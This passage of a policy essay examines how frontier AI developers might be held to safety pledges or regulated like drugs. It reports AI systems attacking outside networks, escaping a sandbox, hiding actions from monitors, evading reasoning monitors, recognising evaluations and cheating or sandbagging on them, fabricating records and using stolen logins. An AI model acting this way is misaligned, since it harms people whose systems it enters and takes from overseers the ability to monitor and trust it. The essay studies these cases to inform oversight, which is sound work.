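The main reason it gives is a collective action problem. If a careful developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive had told *TIME* it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

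In its post, Anthropic also gives reasons that have less to do with rivals. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing does not prove that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were already available by the time such studies ended. Governments also acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, and some of the safeguards it had envisaged were beyond any single company. The research organisation RAND, for example, considers security against the most capable states "currently not possible".

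These are serious arguments, and the two-company game would predict the one about rivals. But Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which it paused while careless rivals moved ahead, had not yet arisen. It withdrew the pledge before any model had forced it to choose between honoring the pledge and keeping its competitive position. Anthropic therefore cannot be said to have broken the promise, but a rival or legislator who had been relying on it could no longer do so.

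In an appendix to the new policy, Anthropic describes when it would still delay a highly capable model. The last row of the table follows from the others.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
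| There is strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model has contained the risk | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good |
| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |
| A competitor is close behind or ahead and is careless | No promise to delay |

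The last row describes an ordinary race. The promise in the second row could still be expensive to keep, because Anthropic would give up the profit from racing against careful rivals. This conditional promise is also more believable than the old one, since a company does best to race when its rival is certain to race. However, a single careless competitor releases Anthropic from it, and Anthropic decides whether the evidence is strong enough. Embedded evaluators at every leading developer would make that evidence much easier to get.

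In return, Anthropic now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. It also plans to have another organisation check about once a year whether it has followed its own procedures. It revised the policy four more times by July, and the 8 July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still contained the appendix on competitors.

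The original policy also influenced others. Anthropic notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and that California, New York and the European Union have since started to require developers to publish such documents. This is good evidence that Amodei's "race to the top" works for practices that are easy to copy. Nobody has reported a rival copying the promise to pause and then keeping it when that required a large sacrifice.

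### The pauses of 2026

Developers slowed down in the summer and autumn of 2026. OpenAI acted first, after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. OpenAI says, in its account of preparing its Astra model for release, that it paused certain frontier training for two weeks to strengthen its network controls, monitoring and alignment training. It held back some larger runs of reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from rewards) for longer. On 28 August it restarted the large run it had paused. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller-scale training and evaluations continued in the meantime.

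A pledge probably played some part in OpenAI's decision to slow Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. Its framework requires a halt at that level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited both the July attack and the Astra results as reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this may have been the first time a frontier developer committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns.

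OpenAI's pause is the best available example of a developer keeping a costly pledge, but several facts weaken it. The attack gave OpenAI a strong reason to stop and repair its systems even without a pledge. OpenAI also wrote the new safety requirements that allowed it to resume. The delay was short, too. AFP reported that OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected customers on 3 September, less than four weeks after the warning. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily, but the government had forced Anthropic's most advanced models off the market in June, so OpenAI had reason to act before officials did.

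OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that the company set teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked. The company had disclosed the pause by 25 September, so it lasted at least six days. It could have lasted up to 29 days, because reports date the model's escape to either 2 or 20 September.

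An accident is a better explanation for this pause than a pledge. Outsiders could also confirm little. In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

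OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence, because the company gave up a planned product. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* that OpenAI called off the launch because the model had failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty. The decision was also consistent with OpenAI's framework, which requires safeguards against a dangerously capable model that might act harmfully on its own.

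On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) still gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company was holding back. By then the delay had lasted between two and a half and seven weeks, depending on which day in October the release had been planned for. The company also said its new requirements, such as a safety review before each stage of development, slow its releases.

OpenAI has not said what the delay cost. It gave up an upgrade to its main product, GPT-6 Astra, which it could still sell. Business customers also have reasons to avoid an assistant that deceives them. The evidence that OpenAI keeps its pledge would be stronger if a danger to other people led it to withhold a model that customers liked.

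Anthropic also paused some work. In an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. Its Claude models had recently entered other organisations' systems without permission. Anthropic had by then gone six months without a general pledge to pause, so it was probably reacting to these incidents. That makes it more likely that OpenAI's pauses, too, were prompted more by accidents than by its framework.

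| Episode | Length | Relevant pledge | Other likely reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses frontier training, August | Two weeks, and longer for the largest runs | Halt at the Critical level | The July attack, and fear of government action |
| Anthropic pauses riskier training, by August | Several weeks | None that clearly required it | Break-ins by its own models |
| OpenAI pauses training again, September | Between 6 and 29 days | None that clearly required it | A model's escape, and public attention after the July attack |
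| OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra, from October | At least two and a half weeks by 18 November | Safeguards against harmful behaviour by the model itself | Customers' dislike of a dishonest product |

Some competitors kept releasing models while OpenAI stopped. xAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later, according to 9to5Mac and Reuters, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon at the end of September. Zuckerberg said that month that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns, but no public agreement required it to.

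The pauses show that a developer can stop even its largest training runs at short notice and restart them later, which matters because a pledge to pause would be worthless if stopping were impractical. They are weaker evidence of whether a developer would hold back for several months while its rivals took its customers. In each case, the company also had good reasons of its own to stop.

### Chemical plants and nuclear reactors

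AI developers have made safety pledges only since about 2023, so older industries offer a longer record. The closest parallel is Responsible Care, a programme the American chemical industry adopted in October 1989. A leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% during the 1980s. The public barely distinguished between chemical companies, so an accident at one company's plant hurt the reputation of them all.

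The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main trade body, therefore made all its members accept ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to reduce pollution continually but did not specify by how much. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and no outsider had to check its report. The association had never expelled a member for poor performance. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law also limits the penalties that competitors may impose on one another.

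In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used the toxic emissions reports that federal law required factories to file, covering 3,606 chemical facilities owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each facility's emissions with the amount expected for its size and part of the industry.

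Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to belong to Responsible Care. After joining, members improved no faster than other companies, and in the simpler analyses they improved more slowly. When King and Lenox used a stricter method, which in effect compares a company before and after it joins or leaves, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Few companies joined or left during the period, so this comparison relied on few cases. The study is good evidence that Responsible Care did not help in its early years, but weaker evidence that it did harm.

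The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. Companies outside the programme began to improve faster after 1990, while members kept improving at about the same rate as before. King and Lenox suggest that membership may have shifted public attention from members to non-members. They also warn that members might have improved more in other areas the codes cover, such as supply chain management, which they hoped to study.

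Responsible Care and the Joint Commitment on AI both call for internal controls without specifying a result, and neither penalizes failure. The Joint Commitment is stronger in one respect, because it requires an outside auditor. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, published by the Tuck School of Business, King, the study's co-author, writes that schemes that work commonly have impartial checks, along with pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation. He adds that a federal report credited the study with a direct role in later improvements to Responsible Care.

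Nuclear power is the main example of an industry that seems to have supervised itself well. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects its members' plants. King and Lenox cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who judged INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents.

But INPO worked alongside the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses every reactor and can shut one down. INPO twice passed its assessment of a plant to the NRC. The commission carried out its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown. Rees called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". An operator that ignored INPO therefore risked a shutdown as well as damage to its reputation.

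The nuclear industry also had few companies, and regulation limited competition between them, so an operator that took time over repairs was unlikely to lose customers to a faster rival. Frontier AI has few leading companies too, but they compete fiercely and hold no licences that a US agency could withdraw. The suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026 showed that the government could improvise a comparable threat. But companies could not have known what would trigger it, and an industry body like INPO could not have used it to enforce a standard.

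INPO is therefore evidence that companies can supervise one another when a licensing regulator backs up that supervision. It offers little support for replacing a regulator with pledges. Even the evidence for supervision with a regulator comes from one industry, and INPO's effect is hard to separate from the NRC's.

King and Lenox relied on emissions figures that every large factory had to report by law, and they point out that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. AI developers do not publish comparable yearly figures on how often their models break into other systems, deceive users or escape their test environments. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents since July, but without similar counts from its rivals, nobody can tell whether the companies that signed the accord are becoming safer than those that did not.

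## Whether an AI model can be tested as a drug is

An agency that approved AI models would need to tell safe models from dangerous ones. In 2024, Carpenter and Ezell examined whether frontier AI meets the conditions that make this possible for drugs. In their account, drug approval depends on a product the regulator can identify, companies it can find, tests that measure risk, testing and development it can observe, and rules it can enforce. They thought AI might not yet meet these conditions but could later. They judged the two greatest obstacles to be enforcement and, perhaps most important, the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk.

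Events since 2024 have made enforcement look somewhat easier, but the risk has become harder to measure in one respect, because newer models can often detect when they are being tested.

### Identifying the product and the company

Every dose of a drug contains the same molecule, so researchers can pool results from thousands of patients, and the regulator knows which product it is judging.

A model changes whenever its developer updates it or a deployer fine-tunes it. Carpenter and Ezell also point to the opposite problem, in which a newly trained model is so similar to an old one that the law might not count it as new. Since they wrote, computing thresholds in EU and California law have made legal definitions firmer by letting a developer work out in advance whether the law will cover a model. But these thresholds identify large models, which are not always dangerous, and smaller models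 can be dangerous too. The thresholds also don't determine when an updated model needs fresh tests.

Suppose a developer updates its model every month and tests each version 10,000 times. After a year it has 120,000 results, but it can combine them only if none of the updates changed the risk. A law could make drug-style testing more suitable for AI models by requiring developers to freeze and number each version they submit, and to agree beforehand which changes require new tests. The FDA has accepted plans of this kind for some AI medical devices since 2020, according to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

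Drug companies are easy to find, because trials are expensive and a company has to come forward to claim a patent. The leading AI developers are also well known. Carpenter and Ezell worried that cheaper training might produce many small developers, which would be harder for a regulator to supervise. So far, the most advanced models still come from a small number of companies, but a regulator could not identify everyone who downloads an open-weight model and modifies it.

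### Seeing the tests and enforcing the rules

The FDA learns the results of a drug trial at roughly the same time as the company, and hospitals and outside statisticians know about the trial too. A company would also struggle to sell an unapproved drug, because insurers generally pay only for listed medicines that a recognised provider has prescribed.

In 2024, Carpenter and Ezell found nothing comparable for AI. They contrasted AI with banking, where American government agencies employed more than 60,000 examiners in 2022. The US government's AI testing office had about 30 staff in 2026.

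Other parts of their account are out of date. President Biden's reporting order, one of their main American examples, is no longer in force. The newer laws in California and Europe and the evaluators inside Anthropic let outsiders see much more than they could in 2024, but no American regulator follows a frontier model's tests as they happen.

The paper's discussion of unreleased models also needs updating. It dealt mainly with theft and imitation, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, and nobody had stolen them. The attack strengthens the case for requiring developers to get approval for some activities before they release anything, which Carpenter and Ezell raised only as a question.

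Suppliers of computing power could help enforce a rule on large training runs, but fine-tuning takes much less computing power and is easier to hide. A law could also bar cloud companies and large business customers from using unapproved models, which would give them a role like that of insurers in the drug market. Rules would be harder to enforce against secret or foreign development.

Drug oversight has gaps too. By 2013, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 follow-up commitments for drugs approved in 2008. An AI regulator could match the FDA without perfect compliance, but if it let a model go on sale on the promise of later studies, it should expect many of them to be late.

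### What a clean test result proves

Drug regulators mostly know which harms to look for. Many medicines strain the liver, and doctors have standard ways to measure the damage and estimate how often it occurs. In an early draft of the argument, *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Carpenter made it an explicit condition that the harmful events be countable and have probabilities attached.

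Even when the harm is well defined, a trial in which no patient is harmed can't rule it out. If a drug harms a fraction p of patients, the chance that all n patients in a trial escape harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this value of p the 95% upper bound, because at any higher rate of harm, a trial with no harm would occur less than 5% of the time.

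A trial in which none of 3,000 patients suffers a certain harm therefore puts the upper bound on the harm's rate at 1 in 1,000. If a million people then take the drug, up to 1,000 could suffer the harm without contradicting the trial.

Suppose a model passes 10,000 independent tests without doing anything harmful. The upper bound on its rate of harm is then 3 in 10,000. If people use the model a billion times a day, there could still be up to 300,000 harmful events daily. The true number may be far lower, even zero, but the tests can't show that. To bring the bound down to one event a day, the developer would need three billion clean tests.

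Computers can run tests far faster than doctors can recruit patients, so a developer could eventually run a very large number of them. It is harder to make the tests a random sample of real use, as the calculation assumes they are. A developer learns little from ten thousand chemistry questions about how a model will behave with access to a company's payroll. OpenAI acknowledged the difficulty on 3 December 2026, when it wrote that it wants models to behave as intended in "far more situations than we can ever test" (RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026)).

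The calculation also covers only harms that the testers thought to count. Carpenter and Ezell compare AI testing to the stress tests that supervisors run to check whether financial institutions would survive various bad scenarios. Supervisors' tests before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a large enough fall in house prices.

### Users who search for weaknesses

Some users of AI models try thousands of prompts until they find one that produces harmful output, whereas patients do not search for a way of taking a pill that makes it poisonous.

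A model might have a flaw that makes it give dangerous help in response to 1 in 100,000 possible requests. Testing it with 10,000 random requests would miss the flaw about 90% of the time. An attacker who automates 300,000 requests has about a 95% chance of finding it, and can then repeat the successful request as often as he likes. If he publishes it, thousands of others can do the same. The rate of harm depends on how hard people look for flaws, which testers cannot measure with a random sample of requests.

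Testers can respond by imitating attackers. The start-up Gray Swan tried 15 attacks that hide malicious instructions in material a model reads, such as a web page. The attacks had a 94.3% chance of compromising the most vulnerable model, from Nvidia, but only a 2.3% chance of compromising Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Given a difference this large, a regulator could reasonably reject the weaker model for work that exposes it to strangers' documents. The 2.3% figure is weaker evidence that Gemini is safe, because it covers only those 15 attacks and an attacker may invent a better one.

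### Models that recognise a test

In drug trials, people who believe they are receiving a treatment often report feeling better. Researchers therefore give some participants a placebo, an inactive imitation of the drug, and don't tell anyone who received which. Hiding a test from an AI model is harder, because the model processes every detail of the artificial setting.

A model's ability to tell that it is being tested is called evaluation awareness. In 2024 Carpenter and Ezell mentioned a related concern, that training might lead advanced models to behave well only when they are being tested. Researchers have since measured how well models can recognise tests and, to a lesser extent, how this changes their behaviour.

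*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a study with co-authors at the UK AI Security Institute, measured how well 12 AI models could tell tests from real use. Each model was given 746 records of AI systems at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and answered up to five questions about each, such as whether the conversation seemed to have arisen naturally. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing would earn 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each family of closed models, the newest scored highest.

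These figures show what models can do when asked. A model may not consider the question in the middle of a task, or may not act differently if it does. Every model that judged the records also found those written by Claude models more like real use, a bias that Li and colleagues could only partly correct. The best performer was Claude Opus 4.6, which several stronger models have since replaced, so the study probably understates what the latest models can do.

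*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months. OpenAI found more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to a passage from its safety report quoted by Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

Anthropic has used tools that read a model's internal workings to check whether it recognizes that it is being tested. In 2024, researchers used such tools mostly on small models, but this is no longer the case. In 43% of the audit records for Claude Mythos 5.2, reviewers found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected something it did. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. These figures don't show whether the awareness made the model behave better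 or worse, as cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

A regulator could correct for a bias that always ran in the same direction, but so far the direction has varied. Two OpenAI researchers, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, compared how six models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar real programming work. The models' written reasoning mentioned being tested in 57.0–83.7% of the test cases and 4.6–23.5% of the real ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). All six heeded warnings less often in the test than in the real work, by 10 to 37 percentage points.

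The models' success seems to have depended most on what they thought the test was about. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly reasoned that it tested whether they would heed warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they reasoned that it tested whether they would resist malicious instructions, presumably because they took the warning for one. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match the test and real cases only approximately, and that six models are a small sample.

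A quick experiment by peralice (2026), reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found a bias in the opposite direction. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts at a task designed to tempt it, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. The experimenter calls the work very tentative, and this comparison used a single artificial task. If the result holds more widely, a test that is obviously a test could understate cheating about fivefold.

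Researchers can also suppress a model's internal signals that represent awareness of being tested. When Anthropic did this to Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly, especially cooperation with harmful requests (Mowshowitz, *Claude Opus 4.6*). Anthropic suggested that the model may have been behaving well because it noticed a test, or that it may use the same signals to recognise real attempts at misuse, in which case suppressing them would weaken a useful defence.

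A model's awareness that it is being tested may often make little difference to how it behaves. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues, which found that reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned being tested. But the paper also describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give an opinion on a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise that it was being evaluated. An approval agency in that position would have to keep the model off the market or approve it without the evidence.

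### Phases, doses and endpoints

Even a model that could not detect when it was being tested would be hard to test like a drug, because the main parts of a drug trial have only rough equivalents in AI testing.

| Part of a drug trial | Nearest equivalent for a model | Where the comparison breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Phase | Access for employees, then for selected customers, then for the public | The model, or a few of its users, can harm people who never joined the trial. |
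| Control group | People who do the same task with only the internet, or with an older model | It measures how much a model helps its users, and doesn't suit the harm that agents do on their own. |
| Dose | How much people use the model, how many copies run at once, and which tools they have | A single correct answer may do more harm than a thousand ordinary ones. |
| Endpoint (the result that counts) | A completed laboratory task, or a successful break-in to a practice network | Nobody can run a trial until a catastrophe happens, so testers need a substitute. |
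| Approved use | A stated purpose, with limits on users and tools | A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and customers invent new ones. |

Drug regulators also use substitutes for the outcome they care about. According to Carpenter and Ezell, regulators in some fields approve most or all new drugs based on a "surrogate endpoint", such as whether a tumour shrinks, because measuring survival would take too long. A surrogate is useful only if it predicts the real outcome, and researchers can check whether it does by following patients for years.

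AI developers often use a model's score on exam questions as a surrogate for how dangerous it is. A model that answers hard questions about viruses might help an amateur make a virus, and one trial has tested whether such a model would.

### A controlled trial in a biology laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI models, and 76 to use the internet only. In 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, the participants attempted five tasks that together model how a laboratory builds a virus from its genetic sequence. The participants worked alone and received no protocols. The researchers who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

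The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus commonly used in gene therapy. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) succeeded, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

AI may have helped with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The difference was significant among people who attended nearly every session. The AI group also got further through 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In an analysis they had not planned, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that AI raised the chance of success in a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

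That range includes both a slight hindrance and a large benefit. The trial was too small because the tasks were harder than expected. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. By a standard formula, a trial would need about 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%. The total of 700 is slightly more than the average Phase III drug trial enrolls.

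The result casts doubt on exam scores as a surrogate for practical help. Leading models outperformed experts on some biology tests but gave these beginners no clear advantage in finishing the work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so the trial found no sign that a larger dose has a larger effect. Some beginners may have lacked the skill to get good answers from the models.

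The trial is much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026. It ran from June to August 2025 with models such as OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, all with their safety filters switched off. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available to participants only in the last weeks. The paper appeared in February 2026, and by December the models used for most of the trial were at least a year and a half old. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result to estimate the worst that a frontier model could do.

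Faster studies tend to be weaker. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes Anthropic's November 2026 description of an exercise in which teams used Claude Mythos 5.2 to work on two scientific problems, one about viruses that infect bacteria and the other about rare-earth metals. Of the 32 participants, 27 thought they could not have finished within the allotted 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. However, no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

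These estimates are opinions, and the laboratory trial gives a reason to distrust opinions about how much AI helps. Over the trial, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those who had it became less convinced that it did. A regulator that wanted reliable evidence would need control groups, and would have to accept that the developer might replace the model before the results were ready.

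### Safety cases

Some researchers think a regulator should ask for a complete argument, called a safety case, instead of a single decisive trial. A safety case explains why a system is safe enough for a particular setting, with evidence for each step. British regulators already require one for nuclear sites and offshore oil platforms. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) describe the main arguments an AI developer could make: the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, outside controls would stop it, or it could cause one but can be trusted not to. For much more powerful systems, they add that a developer could rely on the judgement of other AI systems that have proved credible.

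Showing that a model is unable to help with an attack avoids the problem of counting billions of uses. If the model can't carry out any important step, even with its safeguards removed and an expert helping, it doesn't matter how many people ask. But this is harder to show with each generation of models, as Anthropic found when its models began to pass most quick tests of biological knowledge. A model that recognised a test might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

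An argument from control multiplies the rate at which the model acts harmfully by the rate at which a monitor fails to stop it. In the earlier example, tests could not rule out 300,000 harmful acts a day. If a separate monitor blocked 999 of every 1,000, no more than 300 would get through. This works only if the two failures are independent, which they would not be if the model misbehaved mainly when it could avoid detection. OpenAI reported that, in some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading a monitor that reads its reasoning. A good safety case would therefore have to include attacks on the monitor.

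A safety case sets out the developer's assumptions, so a regulator can challenge each one. It also puts the burden of proof on the company, as drug law does. But a company can write a persuasive argument from poor evidence, and a regulator with few experts may not notice.

### Staged access

Developers already release many models in stages, and a regulator could require approval for each stage. This would limit the damage from a flaw that the tests missed. After n uses without harm, the upper bound on the rate of harm is 3/n. If the next stage allows ten times as many uses, that bound permits at most about 30 harmful events (3/n × 10n), whatever n is. A developer could go from 10,000 tests to a billion uses in five such steps. If the billion uses all came on the first day instead, 300,000 harmful events would be possible.

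The early stages also produce evidence from real use, where a model has fewer signs of a test to recognise. OpenAI monitors real use, runs fixed tests and uses AI agents to search for misbehaviour. Infobae reports that these agents have found models using other people's login details and fabricating records. Such searches can prove that a fault exists but not how often it occurs in ordinary use, so developers also need monitoring.

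Staged access works best for harms that are frequent, visible and small, and somebody has to notice each event before the next stage begins. A malicious customer can behave well until the model is widely available, and a company that chooses its first customers carefully will learn little about the worst customers. A limit of 30 events is also too high if a single event could kill thousands of people.

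### How the FDA would assess generative AI

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper about medical devices that use generative AI, which produces text or other content in response to open-ended requests. Such a device might answer a patient's questions or advise a doctor on treatment. The agency doubts that its tests for ordinary software would be appropriate for these devices. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that nobody can try every input such a device might receive.

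The FDA suggests assessing the device's competence, much as medical schools and licensing boards assess doctors. The device would first undergo broad tests of its medical knowledge, communication and safety. The company would then confirm that the device works with real patients or in realistic conditions. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists several ways to do this, from running the device on old patient records to a full clinical study. One is "shadow deployment", in which the device handles live cases but its answers don't affect anyone's care.

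The amount of evidence needed would depend on how independently a device acts and how much harm a mistake could do. The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards, such as repeated tests and regular checks by doctors on samples of the device's work.

Several of these ideas would transfer to frontier models. Shadow deployment would make it harder for a model to recognise a test, because the requests would be real. It is less suitable for agents, which need a response after each action. If the system doesn't let an agent send a real email or change a real file, somebody has to simulate the result. OpenAI has found that models can notice inconsistencies in such simulations even when the rest of the conversation is genuine.

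The comparison with doctors has limits. A medical student who passes demanding exams has usually also spent years treating patients under supervision. A faulty model can reach far more people than a bad doctor can, giving the same wrong answer to millions in a day. The FDA's plan also depends on the device having a defined medical role, so that examiners know what competence means. Nobody has defined such a role for a model that both writes software and plans experiments.

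The FDA doesn't propose to approve such general-purpose models. Covington notes that the company selling the medical device would have to evaluate the finished product, even if another company's model performs most of the product's functions. The model's developer could voluntarily give the agency confidential information about it. A partner at the law firm Morrison Foerster compares this to how a maker of gel capsules can show the FDA its recipe without revealing it to the drug company that uses them (*4 questions about the FDA's approach to generative AI*, 2026). Filing the information would not mean that the FDA had approved the model.

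Carpenter and Ezell expect regulators to develop better methods by trying them out, as drug regulators did over most of a century. They concede that this could fail if the most severe risks came first and were irreversible. Such learning can also be slow. The FDA says its paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is not even draft guidance. Covington thinks formal policy could be months or years away, because the FDA published a similar discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, followed it with an action plan in 2021, and issued the most important guidance years after that.

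## What delay costs and who bears it

An agency that approved AI models would have to decide on incomplete evidence, so it would sometimes approve a model that does harm or hold back one that would do good. In drug trials, statisticians call the first mistake a Type I error (approving a drug that doesn't work) and the second a Type II error (rejecting one that does). With a fixed amount of evidence, a regulator can make one error rarer only by making the other more common. For example, an agency that rejected every drug would never make a Type I error, but it would reject all the drugs that work.

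### Visible and invisible victims

Critics say officials are too cautious because nobody can identify the patients who die during a delay. *Deadly Overcaution*, from the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute think tank, asks how many people died yesterday waiting for a drug that will start saving lives tomorrow.

Wardell, a pharmacologist who studied drug regulation, gives another reason for official caution. Before approval, a few hundred or a few thousand people take a drug under close supervision. In its first year on sale, several million may take it with much less supervision. An AI agency would face an even faster increase in users, because a developer can offer a model to millions of people in a day.

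The victims of a bad approval can also be hard to see. Thalidomide caused a rare and striking injury, but a painkiller that causes heart attacks in older patients adds to a large number that would have happened anyway. Similarly, an AI model that made fraud slightly easier would add to the many victims fraud already has. Counting the victims of a bad approval, like counting the victims of delay, therefore takes statistics.

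### Fewer new drugs after 1962

*An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) is the best-known attempt to measure the losses from caution. It examines the 1962 law that made companies prove a drug's effectiveness. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with new active chemicals a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

Peltzman estimated what would have happened without the law by fitting an equation to data from 1948 to 1962. The equation predicted the number of new drugs from prescription sales, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. It predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, so he attributed the whole drop to the law. A comparison with Britain provides some support. The United States introduced 13% more new drugs than Britain in 1960 and 1961, but 48% fewer from 1966 to 1971.

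The drop in new drugs would have been good for patients if the missing drugs had been useless. Peltzman reasoned that if companies had been misleading doctors, sales of a new drug would fall as doctors learned the truth. He compared prices and market shares one year and four years after launch, found little change, and concluded that patients had wasted very little money on ineffective drugs. He estimated that the law cost patients a net $330 million to $400 million a year, equivalent to a 5–10% tax on prescriptions.

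He also checked his result against expert opinion. California kept a list of drugs it would pay for on behalf of poor patients. The list included 43% of the new drugs from 1946 to 1962 but only 29% of those from 1964 to 1970, even though the FDA had judged the later ones effective.

The weakest part of the study is its assumption that doctors learn quickly. In *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, Seidman points out that doctors do not pay for the drugs they prescribe and generally cannot learn much from experience without large controlled experiments. The FDA's review of older drugs supports him. It found about 30% of them ineffective, so steady sales do not show that a drug works.

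The number of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed, which also complicates Peltzman's argument. He attributes that earlier fall to changes in the market, but his equation is based on only 15 years of data. His main estimate also leaves out safety. He tried to measure that separately by comparing the harm from an occasional drug like thalidomide with the harm from delaying major advances. Seidman calls this comparison highly speculative.

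The law probably reduced the number of new drugs substantially. Nobody knows how many of the missing drugs would have worked, so Peltzman's dollar figures are much less reliable than his count.

### The lag behind Europe

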